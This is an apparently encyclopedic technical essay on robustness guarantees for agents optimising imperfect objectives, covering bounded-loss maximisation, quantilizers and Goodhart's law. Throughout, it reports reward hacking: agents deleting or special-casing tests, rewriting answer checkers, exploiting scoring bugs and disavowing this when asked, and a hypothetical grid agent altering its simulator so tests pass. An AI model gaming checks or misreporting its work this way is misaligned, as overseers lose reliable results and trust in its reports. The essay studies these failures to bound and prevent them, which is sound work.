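# Formal robustness guarantees for optimising agents: quantilizers, bounded loss and their combination

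## Acting on an objective that is partly wrong

An optimising agent looks for the action that scores highest on the objective it is given. That objective is nearly always a stand-in, because designers want many things and can measure only some of them. An agent that optimises hard for the measurable part can do badly on everything else. Formal robustness guarantees are theorems that set a lower bound on how good the result will be, under an assumption about the gap between the stated objective and the intended one. They usually also identify the policy with the highest lower bound.

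The usual example of acting on a partly wrong objective is a boat in the racing video game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes training a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, to play the game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

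Nearly all human players, given the same scoring rule, would try to finish the race. So the score was presumably a tolerable measure of racing for what people usually do in the game, and it failed on something they hardly ever do. Much of the theory depends on this difference between common and rare behaviour.

The problem persists in systems newer than game-playing agents. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes cases in which models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task set-up. When asked about such strategies, the models disavowed them. Developers also train coding agents on real software repositories and reward them when hidden tests pass. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that passing the tests only approximates the real aim, a correct fix. An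 agent can pass by deleting tests or special-casing their inputs. Probably the clearest example is *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed of arithmetic puzzles in which the agent can also alter the puzzle or the file that checks its answer. Because the true reward there is exact and easy to compute, the researchers can identify every attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, which is how they define reward hacking.

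### The hidden term and the game

The set A contains the actions open to the agent. An action can be a single move or a complete policy for a long task. The proxy objective U gives a number U(a) for each action, and this is the objective the agent has. The true objective V gives the number the designers actually care about, which nobody can compute in full. The difference is the hidden term:

I(a) = V(a) − U(a)

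Circling in the lagoon has a high U and a low V, so its hidden term is very negative.

The base distribution D is a probability distribution over actions that the designers trust to be fairly safe, such as recorded human play. The agent's strategy S is the distribution from which it draws its action. If the agent always takes the same action, S puts all its weight on that action. Two strategies serve as reference points: the maximiser, which takes the action with the highest U, and the imitator, which draws from D, so that S = D. E_S[V] is the expected true value when the agent draws its action from S, and E_D[V] is the expected true value when it draws from D.

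The agent does not know I, and the theorems handle this ignorance with a game. The agent picks S, knowing U, D and some set of hidden terms that the designers consider possible. An adversary looks at S and picks from that set the hidden term that makes the expected true value lowest. The guarantee of S is what remains:

guarantee of S = min over allowed I of E_S[U + I]

The best strategy, by this standard, is the one with the highest guarantee. The adversary is a modelling device that covers every possible hidden term at once. This makes the standard pessimistic, since a strategy with a poor guarantee may still do well in practice. Randomising can help because the adversary sees the distribution S but must choose the hidden term before the agent draws its action.

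If the hidden term I is unrestricted, no strategy can guarantee a lower bound on the expected value of V. For any strategy S and any number m, setting I(a) = −m for every action a gives E_S[V] = E_S[U] − m, which falls below any proposed bound as m grows.

That applies to the imitator too. Every theorem in the field therefore assumes some restriction on I, and disagreements about which policy to use are ultimately about which restriction is true. A guarantee also fails if the true hidden term lies outside the allowed set. Some results replace the set with a probability distribution over hidden terms. These assume realizability, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Other results bound regret, the true value an agent loses compared with the best available strategy.

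Jessica Taylor began the formal work in two forum posts, dated 28 September 2015 and 9 January 2016 in the index at LessWrong's *Quantilization*. While a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), she proposed the quantilizer in a paper for an AAAI-16 workshop (announced in MIRI's *New paper*). A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the top few percent of a trusted distribution of actions.

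Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, later provided a common frame, the "robust reward problem". It consists of an action set, an explicit reward U, a set of possible implicit rewards, and a distribution D that comes from human demonstrations. The agent chooses S, and its performance is the explicit reward plus the implicit one. (Carey's U* is V here.) Theorems that restrict the implicit reward in different ways can therefore be stated as the same problem with different sets of implicit rewards, so their guarantees can be compared directly.

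### Three bounds and a running example

A toy case makes the bounds easier to compare. Let the actions be the numbers from 0 to 1, let D be uniform over them, and let the proxy score be U(a) = a. The maximiser takes a = 1 and scores 1. The imitator draws an action from D and has an expected proxy score of 0.5. Ranking any D's actions by proxy score and labelling each with its percentile gives uniform labels, ties aside, so the only real simplification is that the score rises in a straight line.

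Three restrictions on the hidden term recur:

- The uniform bound c: I(a) ≥ −c for every action. The proxy overstates the true value by at most c, whatever the agent does. "Bounded loss" has this meaning from here on.
- The average bound k: E_D[I] ≥ −k. The proxy overstates the true value by at most k in expectation, when the action comes from the base distribution.
- The upside bound b: I(a) ≤ b for every action. The true value exceeds the proxy by at most b.

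(Carey uses the letter c for an upper limit in one theorem and for a lower limit in another; the letters b and c keep them apart here.)

Two guarantees follow without the upside bound. In the example, the maximiser has a true value of at least 1 − c under the uniform bound, because its proxy score is 1 and the hidden term can subtract at most c. Under the average bound, the imitator has an expected true value of at least 0.5 − k, because k limits its expected hidden term.

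Carey calls the average bound "k-adequacy" and defends it by arguing that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but the teacher's own behaviour will still reflect it. For example, someone who forgets to tell a learner driver not to hit cyclists will usually avoid hitting them when driving. The omitted term may still assign a very large loss to actions the teacher never takes, and the bound does not limit the loss from any one of those actions.

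The upside bound limits how far the proxy can understate V. It is useful because large errors of opposite sign can cancel in an average. Suppose that in the running example I(a) is −1,000 on the upper half of the actions and +1,000 on the lower half. The average under D is zero, so the average bound holds with k = 0, and the imitator has an expected true value of 0.5. An agent that draws only from the upper half has an expected proxy score of 0.75 but an expected true value of −999.25. The loss would be greater still if 1,000 were replaced with a larger number. Limiting the positive errors also limits how much harm they can offset while the average bound still holds.

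Whether the restriction is plausible depends on the task. In one of Carey's test environments, a pinball game, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The proxy is the game score, and the hidden term is a penalty proportional to the time the ball spends trapped. The hidden term is never positive, so b = 0. In another environment, a car has to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewards displacement to the right. Carey treats the hidden term in this case as unbounded above and below.

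When b = 0, we can drop the minus signs by using the hidden cost C(a) = −I(a), which is never negative. The average bound is then E_D[C] ≤ k.

### An average is not a maximum

The values c and k represent different kinds of knowledge, not a strict and a relaxed version of the same assumption. In the running example with b = 0 and k = 0.01, we can consider three hidden costs that all satisfy the bound exactly.

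| Hidden cost | Average under D | Imitator's expected V | Maximiser's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every action | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 1 on the top hundredth of the actions | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 10,000 on the top millionth of the actions | 0.01 | 0.49 | −9,999 |

The imitator cannot tell these worlds apart and does not need to, but the maximiser's results in them range from almost perfect to ruinous. A uniform bound of c implies an average bound of at most c, since the average of numbers that never exceed c cannot exceed c. However, an average bound of k above zero, however small, does not imply any uniform bound.

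The maximiser and the imitator differ in their density ratio, S(a)/D(a), which measures how many times more often the agent takes an action than the base distribution does. The ratio is 1 everywhere for the imitator but has no limit for the maximiser, because the maximiser always takes a single action that D almost never picks. An average under D carries over to another strategy only to the extent that this ratio is limited, and the quantilizer limits it.

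The two bounds also require different evidence. One can estimate an average by drawing actions from D, inspecting each carefully and taking the mean cost. A uniform bound covers actions nobody has ever taken, so it needs an argument about the structure of the situation, for instance that the agent has no means of doing more than a certain amount of damage. But sampling can miss rare disasters, so the average bound also needs some assumption about them. In the table's last row, a sample of a thousand actions has roughly a one in a thousand chance of including a costly one, and if it includes none, the estimated average cost is zero.

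In trained systems, the errors seem to concentrate in the outputs that optimisation favours. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a high proxy reward accompanies genuine quality early in training, but that strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were scarce in the data used to build the reward, where the proxy no longer tracks quality. This pattern is closer to the lower rows of the table than to the top one.

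*Correlated Proxies* (2024) also uses knowledge about the base distribution. It counts a proxy as reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. High correlation gives the maximiser little protection. In the second row of the table, U and V have a correlation of about 0.94 under D, but the maximiser gets a true value of 0 while the imitator gets 0.49. Correlation also cannot replace k, because it does not limit the average error. If V were U minus 1,000 for every action, the correlation would be perfect and the average error would be 1,000.

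### Goodhart's law

This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional form, selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. In the extremal form, selection reaches extreme cases where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal form, the intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. In the adversarial form, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy.

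The lower rows of the table are a small example of the extremal form. The regressional form is milder but harder to avoid. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that it affects every inexact measure, because part of a very high score is probably due to luck. The game against an adversary covers any of these mechanisms, provided the resulting hidden term still satisfies the bounds.

That proviso matters most in the causal case. The frame treats I(a) as a fixed property of the action, whoever performs it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speed to place windmills, which then change the wind. If an agent's actions alter the setting in that way, the average error that the designers measured while people were acting may no longer hold once the agent takes over.

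## Maximising when the error is bounded everywhere

The case for plain maximisation assumes that the proxy never overstates the true value by more than c, whichever action is chosen. Under that assumption, accepting a lower proxy score gives no protection. An imitator has the same worst-case error as the maximiser but a lower proxy score, so its guaranteed true value is lower.

Maximisation can also find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, which imitation cannot do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that capable maximisers are dangerous, but also points out that a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

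### The guarantee and the regret bound

Under the uniform bound, the maximiser's guarantee is max U − c, and no strategy has a higher one.

Let â be the action with the highest proxy score. The first half holds for the same reason as in the running example: the hidden term can subtract at most c from U(â). For the second half, take any strategy S. The adversary may choose I(a) = −c for every action, because the assumption allows it, and then

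E_S[V] = E_S[U] − c ≤ max U − c

This also gives the exact guarantee of every strategy, E_S[U] − c. In the running example with c = 0.1, the guarantee is 0.9 for the maximiser, 0.4 for the imitator and 0.65 for an agent that draws from the upper half of the actions. A larger c lowers all three equally, so their order never changes. Designers therefore need neither c nor a base distribution to choose between strategies. They need c to decide whether to run the agent at all: if leaving it switched off is worth 0.5, the maximiser's guarantee is better only when c is below 0.5. (Carey proves the maximiser's lower bound in a setting that also imposes the average bound and leaves the upside unlimited, a combination that needs separate treatment.)

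The optimality claim concerns only the guaranteed level of V. The worst hidden term here lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the maximiser has still picked the best action available. A designer may instead care about regret, which the uniform bound alone does not limit, because V could exceed U by any amount on an action the agent passed over.

A two-sided bound does limit it. Suppose that U and V differ by at most ε for every action, and let a* be the action with the highest true value. Then

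V(a*) ≤ U(a*) + ε ≤ U(â) + ε ≤ V(â) + 2ε

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because â has the highest proxy score. So the maximiser's regret is at most 2ε.

No strategy can do much better than this in general. If n actions share the same proxy score, the adversary can add ε to the action that S is least likely to take and subtract ε from the others. S takes that action with probability at most 1/n, so its regret is at least 2ε(1 − 1/n). Randomising halves the worst-case regret when two actions are tied but barely reduces it when a thousand are.

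If the hidden term lies between −c and b, the same argument limits regret to b + c. Adding a constant to U raises c and lowers b by the same amount, so the sum does not change. For example, a proxy that overstates every action by exactly 1,000 has c = 1,000 and b = −1,000, so maximising it causes no regret.

### Errors that add up over time

Most agents act more than once. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which the agent takes an action in some state, receives a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the state and the action. A discount factor γ below 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. An "action" in the theorems above now means a complete policy, and U and V are its discounted totals. If the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most ε at every step, the totals differ by at most

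ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

and the maximiser's regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100, and an error of 0.01 per step allows a regret of at most 2. An error of 0.5 per step raises the bound to 100, the largest possible total, so the bound gives no guarantee for errors of 0.5 or more. As a share of the largest possible total, the regret is at most 2ε for any discount factor, so a long horizon does not make reward errors proportionally worse.

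Errors in predicting the next state can distort a policy's predicted value much more than errors in reward. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, study how both kinds of error affect that value. With only reward errors, their bound reduces to ε/(1 − γ), and they construct a case that reaches it. They also derive the doubled bound on regret by the argument given above. If every reward is right but the model misplaces half a percent of the probability of the next state, then at γ = 0.99 the older form of the lemma allows the predicted value to be wrong by 49.5 out of 100, and Lobel and Parr's sharper form allows 33.1. For an agent that plans with a learned model, c therefore has to cover mistakes about consequences as well as about what is valuable.

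Bounds of this kind are usually loose in practice. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) extends the lemma to agents that train inside a learned model with a learned reward. The extended bound held in all 525 configurations tested. The median error was about 1.5 percent of the bound, but in the worst configurations the error was more than 99.9 percent of it. These tests evaluated given policies. An optimiser favours policies whose value the errors overstate, so its error may be closer to the bound.

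### A bound on the verifier's divergence

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, reach a similar guarantee from a different assumption. They consider agents that train against a verifier, a program or model that judges whether a task succeeded. Let P be the distribution of outcomes according to the verifier and P* the real distribution. (Ding and Wang use the letter V for P, which would be confusing here.) They make three assumptions: the reward R lies between −M and M, training optimises the expected reward under P, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from P*, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most ε nats. Their conclusion is

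E_P*[R] ≥ E_P[R] − M√(2ε)

The proof is correct. The difference between the two expectations is the sum of (P − P*)R over outcomes. This is at most M times the sum of |P − P*| in absolute value, or 2M times the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(ε/2), so the expectations differ by at most M√(2ε).

With a divergence of 0.02 nats, the real expected reward can fall short by up to 0.2M, a tenth of the reward's range. From 2 nats upwards, the permitted loss is the entire range, so the bound gives no information. Ding and Wang say the bound cannot be improved in general under the divergence assumption alone, but that is true only in the limit of small ε. At 2 nats, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality lowers the permitted loss from 2M to about 1.86M without any further assumptions.

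The result is a uniform bound with c = M√(2ε), provided the divergence limit holds for every policy that training could produce. Measuring the divergence on an earlier policy does not establish this. The assumption also excludes the most blatant reward hacking. If an agent rewrites the file that checks its answers, as the agents in Countdown-Code could, the verifier reports success with certainty while the true probability of success is zero, so the divergence is infinite.

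### Where the bound has to hold

The regret proof uses the error bound at only two actions, a* and â, and the guarantee uses it only at â. For the guarantee, the designers therefore need a small error only at the action the optimiser finds, but they do not know in advance which one that will be.

Optimisation also tends to pick an action with a large error. Suppose n actions have the same true value, and their proxy errors are drawn independently and uniformly between −c and c. The average error is zero, but the maximiser picks the action with the largest overstatement. That overstatement averages c(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is about 0.82c with ten actions and 0.998c with a thousand. A strong optimiser's expected loss can therefore be close to the most the bound permits, even when typical errors are harmless.

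The action it finds is also the one that people are least likely to have inspected, since it may score higher than anything they have tried. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a test in which a few errors in the reward were enough to make the optimal policy a poor one. The researchers generated three small random decision problems and, in each, added a bonus to the reward for three transitions, leaving the proxy exactly right everywhere else. The policies that were optimal for the three proxies fell at the 19th, 12th and 17th percentiles of true return. An audit that missed the three altered transitions in one of these problems would have found no errors in its proxy. The researchers chose the size of the bonus to get a result like this, so the test doesn't show how often such errors occur.

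One could instead measure the error on the states and actions that the trained policy visits. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines misalignment as the average gap between proxy and true reward there. This is the right error to measure, but the average can only be computed once there is a policy, and it changes when further training changes the policy.

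Theorists still assume a uniform error bound, partly because the assumption is hard to replace. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves regret bounds for errors bounded at every point. It leaves for future work errors measured under the agent's own behaviour and heavy-tailed errors, which are rare but can be huge. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) assumes only that a reward model's average squared error is at most ε. For every learning method, some true reward consistent with that limit forces a regret of order √(Cε). The coverage factor C grows when the data under-represent actions that matter, so regret can be large even when the average error is small.

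Capping the proxy, for example by clipping every score to lie between 0 and 1, is not enough to make the uniform bound true, because it doesn't limit how bad an action can be. In the running example U never exceeds 1, and the maximiser could still end up with V = −9,999. A cap produces a finite c only if V also has a lower bound. If V is never below −L and U is never above 1, then c can be as large as 1 + L. With that c, a maximiser with a proxy score of 1 is guaranteed only that V is at least −L, which we already knew from the lower bound.

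### How much a capable maximiser needs to be told

Marklund and colleagues study a setting where V is bounded below. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, so if the proxy uses the same scale, the uniform bound holds with c = 2. This bound is useless because the best it can guarantee is a true reward of −1, which is already the minimum. They ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before maximising it gives a tolerable result.

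In their model, the environment fixes the probability of each outcome under each policy. They call objectives "consequentialist" when rewards depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about, and the model uses only such objectives. The designer first supplies the proxy, then the agent learns the environment completely and adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

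Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference values. The "contemporary value" is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. The "primordial value" is the best that an agent can expect if it knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward function that carries no information about the true one. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition. They assume that the second result is much worse, and they count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold t between the two values.

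Their first theorem gives the minimum information, in bits, that the proxy must carry about the true reward for the maximiser to reach t:

bits ≥ d(t, h)/p

where d(t, h) = t log₂(t/h) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − h)).

Here h is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. The number p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent trying to produce the most attainable outcome would succeed. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that the true reward is independent of what the environment makes attainable.

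A simple case explains the division by p. Suppose the outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups and only one group will be attainable, but the designer does not know which. The proxy must therefore put a good outcome at the top of every group. Because the rewards are independent, information about one group does not help with another. Each group needs about d(t, h) bits on average, so the total is d(t, h)/p. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency plan that lists enough safe outcomes for one of them to be attainable.

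Their practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. The proxy counts outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a change accepted. The designer can patch this failure after noticing it, but there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

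The theorem does not imply numbers of that size. With t = 0.5, h = 0.01 and p = one in a million, d(t, h) is about 2.3 bits and the requirement is about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes. It becomes prohibitive only if h or p is astronomically small. The terabyte figure is also the information needed to write down one particular outcome, whereas the theorem depends roughly on the information needed to pick out any safe outcome. That is the logarithm of the ratio of all outcomes to safe ones, and it could be far lower. So the proof seems sound, but the claim that safe specification is impractical depends on how rare safe outcomes are. The paper's argument about that rarity is informal.

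The theorem's assumption that outcomes are independent is also strong, since it means that learning one blackout is bad tells us nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells, with every outcome in a cell having the same reward. The formula is the same, except that p now refers to the most attainable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that p may still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If instead a cell held 1,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with probability 1/1,000, the cell would be attainable with probability 0.63, and the factor 1/p would drop from 1,000 to about 1.6. Real tasks presumably fall between these two cases.

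The theorem also limits how few bits a proxy with a two-sided uniform error bound can contain. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward at every outcome, the maximiser's result is within 2ε of the best available. If that best result is at least 2ε above t, the maximiser avoids catastrophe, so under the theorem's conditions the proxy must contain at least d(t, h)/p bits.

A third theorem, "Goldilocks' Law", concerns agents with limited capability. The agent chooses a distribution over policies that maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. At λ = 0 it uses that mixture and gets the contemporary value. The theorem is that for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget and some λ above zero let the agent beat the contemporary value. The only condition is that the uninformed policies sometimes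 differ in true value.

To prove this, Marklund and colleagues construct the proxy as a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent random noise. As λ increases from zero, the agent's expected true reward initially rises at a rate of η times the expected variance of true value among the uninformed policies, which is positive. A little optimisation therefore helps, even though unlimited optimisation of a proxy with too little information is catastrophic. But this is an existence result for a proxy with unsystematic errors. Optimising a proxy with systematic errors might do harm from the start, and the theorem gives no method for finding a good λ.

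The model does not let the designer correct the proxy while the agent is working, though Marklund and colleagues regard such feedback as a promising remedy. It also excludes objectives that score actions directly, as in imitation, and systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy with frozen parameters, since these systems do not explicitly maximise anything once deployed. According to the abstract, the results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development. That may be true, but it would not show that the trained systems maximise those objectives.

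### Tasks with limited losses

A defender of maximisation can reply that many tasks, unlike running an energy grid, limit how much harm an agent can do. A chess program on an isolated computer can at worst lose the game, and a purchasing agent with £50 in a prepaid account and no authority to sign contracts can waste at most £50. The physical or legal arrangement sets these limits, so nobody has to inspect every action to establish them.

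This is a good reply, but it usually establishes only a floor under V, which is a weaker result than a small c. The £50 limit caps the loss equally for the imitator and the maximiser. If the floor is all the designers know, every strategy has the same guarantee, and the argument for maximising is that the possible gain justifies a loss they can accept.

Favouring the maximiser specifically requires a limit on the gap between U and V. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) gives such a limit for a small simulated cleaning task. An agent trained only on the proxy found two ways to game it. The researchers proved an exact equation relating the proxy reward, the true reward and a measurable cost, so that a hard constraint on the cost gives a lower bound on true performance. The equation is specific to that environment and requires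 a signal that captures the whole gap. Nobody has such a signal in most tasks, which is why those tasks have a hidden term.

A liability cap limits what a company pays, but its customers may bear the rest of the loss, so the cap puts a floor under V only if V excludes customers' losses. Ding and Wang restrict their argument to tasks whose outcomes someone can check independently, such as whether a payment cleared or a shipment arrived. This helps with measurement but does not by itself limit the damage. Physical limits must also be out of the agent's reach. In the energy grid example, the shutdown thresholds limited losses, but the agent had permission to change them.

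## Quantilizing when the error is bounded on average

Designers who cannot justify a uniform bound may still be able to justify an average one. Suppose for now that the hidden cost C is never negative, so the average bound is E_D[C] ≤ k. The imitator is then guaranteed E_D[U] − k, but it gets no better at the task than the people it copies. Taylor's quantilizer improves on D by a controlled amount, but its hidden cost can be larger.

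### The exact rule

A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score and draws from the top fraction q, where each action counts by its probability under D. Let t be the lowest score such that D gives the actions scoring above t a total probability of at most q. The quantilizer's strategy is

S(a) = D(a)/q if U(a) > t

S(a) = w·D(a)/q if U(a) = t

S(a) = 0 if U(a) < t

The weight w makes the probabilities add up to 1. It equals (q − D(U > t))/D(U = t), which lies between 0 and 1. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the imitator. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that have positive probability under D.

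For example, suppose four equally likely actions have scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1, and q = 0.5. The threshold is 2. Under Taylor's way of handling ties, the top action gets a probability of 0.5, the two tied actions get 0.25 each and the last gets nothing. Carey puts tied actions in an arbitrary order and fills the quota from the top, so one of them gets 0.5 and the other gets nothing. The expected proxy score is 2.5 either way.

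The choice matters more when the tie is at the top. Suppose a coding agent's proxy is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and 30 percent of the solutions drawn from D pass. With q = 0.01, Taylor's rule spreads the probability over all the passing solutions, so none becomes more than about 3.3 times as likely as it was under D. Ordering the tied solutions arbitrarily would select a hundredth of D's solutions and make each 100 times as likely, with no gain in proxy score. If 3 percent of D's solutions pass without being correct fixes, the agent would submit an incorrect fix a tenth of the time under Taylor's rule, but could submit one every time under an arbitrary order.

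### The limit on expected cost

Since w is at most 1, the definition gives S(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. The quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Multiplying by C(a), which is never negative, and adding up over the actions gives

E_S[C] = Σ S(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)C(a) = E_D[C]/q ≤ k/q

and therefore

E_S[V] ≥ E_S[U] − k/q

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of D, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold for every non-negative cost function, so designers do not need to know what the proxy has left out. They only need an upper limit on the expected cost of actions drawn from D.

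MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing, which means choosing any action that is good enough. One objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since a maximiser would easily pass any reasonable threshold. In a quantilizer, the density limit limits this risk. If the people D is based on would build a maximiser once in a billion decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in ten million.

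The theorem limits expected cost but not how bad the worst single outcome can be. An action that D takes once in a million decisions may come up as often as once in ten thousand for a 0.01-quantilizer. Whether that is tolerable depends on the action. The bound also covers only one draw, and an agent that quantilizes repeatedly raises further problems.

### Why no other strategy does better

Suppose a strategy S has at most 1/q times the expected cost of D for every non-negative cost function. For any action a*, this includes the cost function that is 1 at a* and 0 elsewhere. Its expected cost is S(a*) under S and D(a*) under D, so S(a*) ≤ D(a*)/q. This holds for every action a*, so the strategy's density ratio is at most 1/q everywhere. The limit on cost and the limit on the density ratio are therefore equivalent.

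Among the strategies that satisfy it, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. Let Q be the q-quantilizer, t its threshold and S any other strategy within the limit. The probabilities of both add up to 1, so subtracting t from every score changes nothing in the comparison:

E_Q[U] − E_S[U] = Σ (Q(a) − S(a))(U(a) − t)

Every term on the right is at least zero. Above the threshold, Q(a) is at the limit D(a)/q, so neither factor is negative. Below the threshold, Q(a) is zero, so neither factor is positive. At the threshold, the second factor is zero.

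For every strategy S, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good. Let r be the largest density ratio of S. The adversary can put the entire cost on an action where S reaches that ratio, by setting C(a) = k/D(a) there and zero elsewhere. The average cost under D is then k, but the expected cost to S is rk, so the guarantee of S is E_S[U] − rk. A quantilizer with q = 1/r does at least as well, because its proxy score is at least as high and its expected cost is at most rk. Carey proves a version of this result and credits it to Taylor.

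An agent that always takes the same action a has a density ratio of 1/D(a), so its guarantee is U(a) − k/D(a). If D takes that action half the time, the loss is at most 2k and the guarantee may be excellent. If D chooses evenly among a thousand actions and k = 0.02, the guarantee is U(a) − 20. In the running example, D spreads its probability over a continuum, so every action has probability zero and there is no lower bound. As Carey points out, the same problem affects agents that add a bonus for resembling the demonstrations and then take the action with the highest total. The bonus may steer such an agent towards ordinary actions, but the adversary still knows exactly which action it will take.

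### Choosing q

In the running example, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the quantilizer's guarantee is

1 − q/2 − k/q

Setting the derivative to zero gives q = √(2k). For k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2. Each of the two deductions is then 0.1, so the guarantee is 0.80.

| q | Expected proxy score | Largest expected cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitator) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
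| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

Moderate errors in q are cheap here, but below q = 0.04 the guarantee is worse than the imitator's and falls quickly.

The same reasoning works for any proxy. Widening the top fraction a little admits actions with a score of t, which raises the guarantee while t is above it and lowers the guarantee once t is below it. The threshold score therefore equals the guarantee at the best q, as in the example, where both are 0.80. If the average score under D exceeds the lowest score by less than k, widening always helps and imitation is best. Outright maximisation is never best when k is above zero and the average score under D is finite, because k/q eventually outgrows any gain in score as q shrinks.

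Choosing q therefore requires an estimate of k, whereas a designer who relies on the uniform bound can choose the maximiser without knowing c. If a designer believes k is 0.02 and sets q to 0.2, but k is really 0.2, the guarantee is −0.1, while imitation would have guaranteed 0.3. Taylor also considers an agent that may decline to act. If doing nothing is worth zero, this agent should act only when the best quantilizer's guarantee is positive.

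The size of k also limits what a quantilizer can usefully attempt. Suppose a solution to a research problem is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, and people find an apparent solution once in ten thousand attempts. To always produce an apparent solution, a quantilizer needs q to be at most 1/10,000, so its guarantee is at best 1 − 10,000k. This guarantee is useful only if k is well below 1/10,000, which means that most of the apparent solutions people find are real and their failed attempts do almost no hidden harm. This seems to me a more serious limit on the method for ambitious tasks than any flaw in the proof.

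### The quantilizer as one side of a game

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy describes the quantilizer as the agent's equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game. The agent chooses S, and an adversary chooses a non-negative cost function C whose average under D is at most 1. The agent's payoff is the expected value of U − ηC, where η has the role of k. At equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

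At the equilibrium of the running example with k = 0.02, the adversary sets the cost, in the original units, at a − 0.8 for actions above 0.8 and at zero for the rest. The average cost under D is 0.02, and U − C is level at 0.8 across the top fifth of the actions. No strategy can get more than 0.8 against this cost function, which confirms that none has a higher guarantee. The maximiser would also get 0.8, but the adversary could make the maximiser's result far worse by moving the entire cost to the top action, whereas no change of cost function lowers the 0.2-quantilizer's result.

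Kosoy sets η to the average overstatement under D, counting the overstatement as zero for actions where the proxy understates V. The value of the game is then a lower bound on the expected V even if some actions are better than the proxy indicates. Taylor's second forum post gets a similar result by treating U as an estimate of V whose average absolute error under D is at most k. The V that is worst for the agent never exceeds U, because raising V above U would use up part of the error allowance without hurting the agent. The problem therefore reduces to the original one, which a quantilizer solves.

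These definitions are stricter than a limit on the average hidden term. In the earlier case where the hidden term is −1,000 on the upper half of the actions and +1,000 on the lower half, its average is zero. But Kosoy's average overstatement is 500 and Taylor's average absolute error is 1,000, so the danger is visible under both definitions.

### Counting errors instead of averaging them

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) limit the number of errors. Their agent moves among N states with rewards between 0 and 1, and at most m of the states display a false reward. They rejected the assumption that the error is small in every state because all their motivating examples, including the boat race, violate it. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common, meaning that for any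 δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

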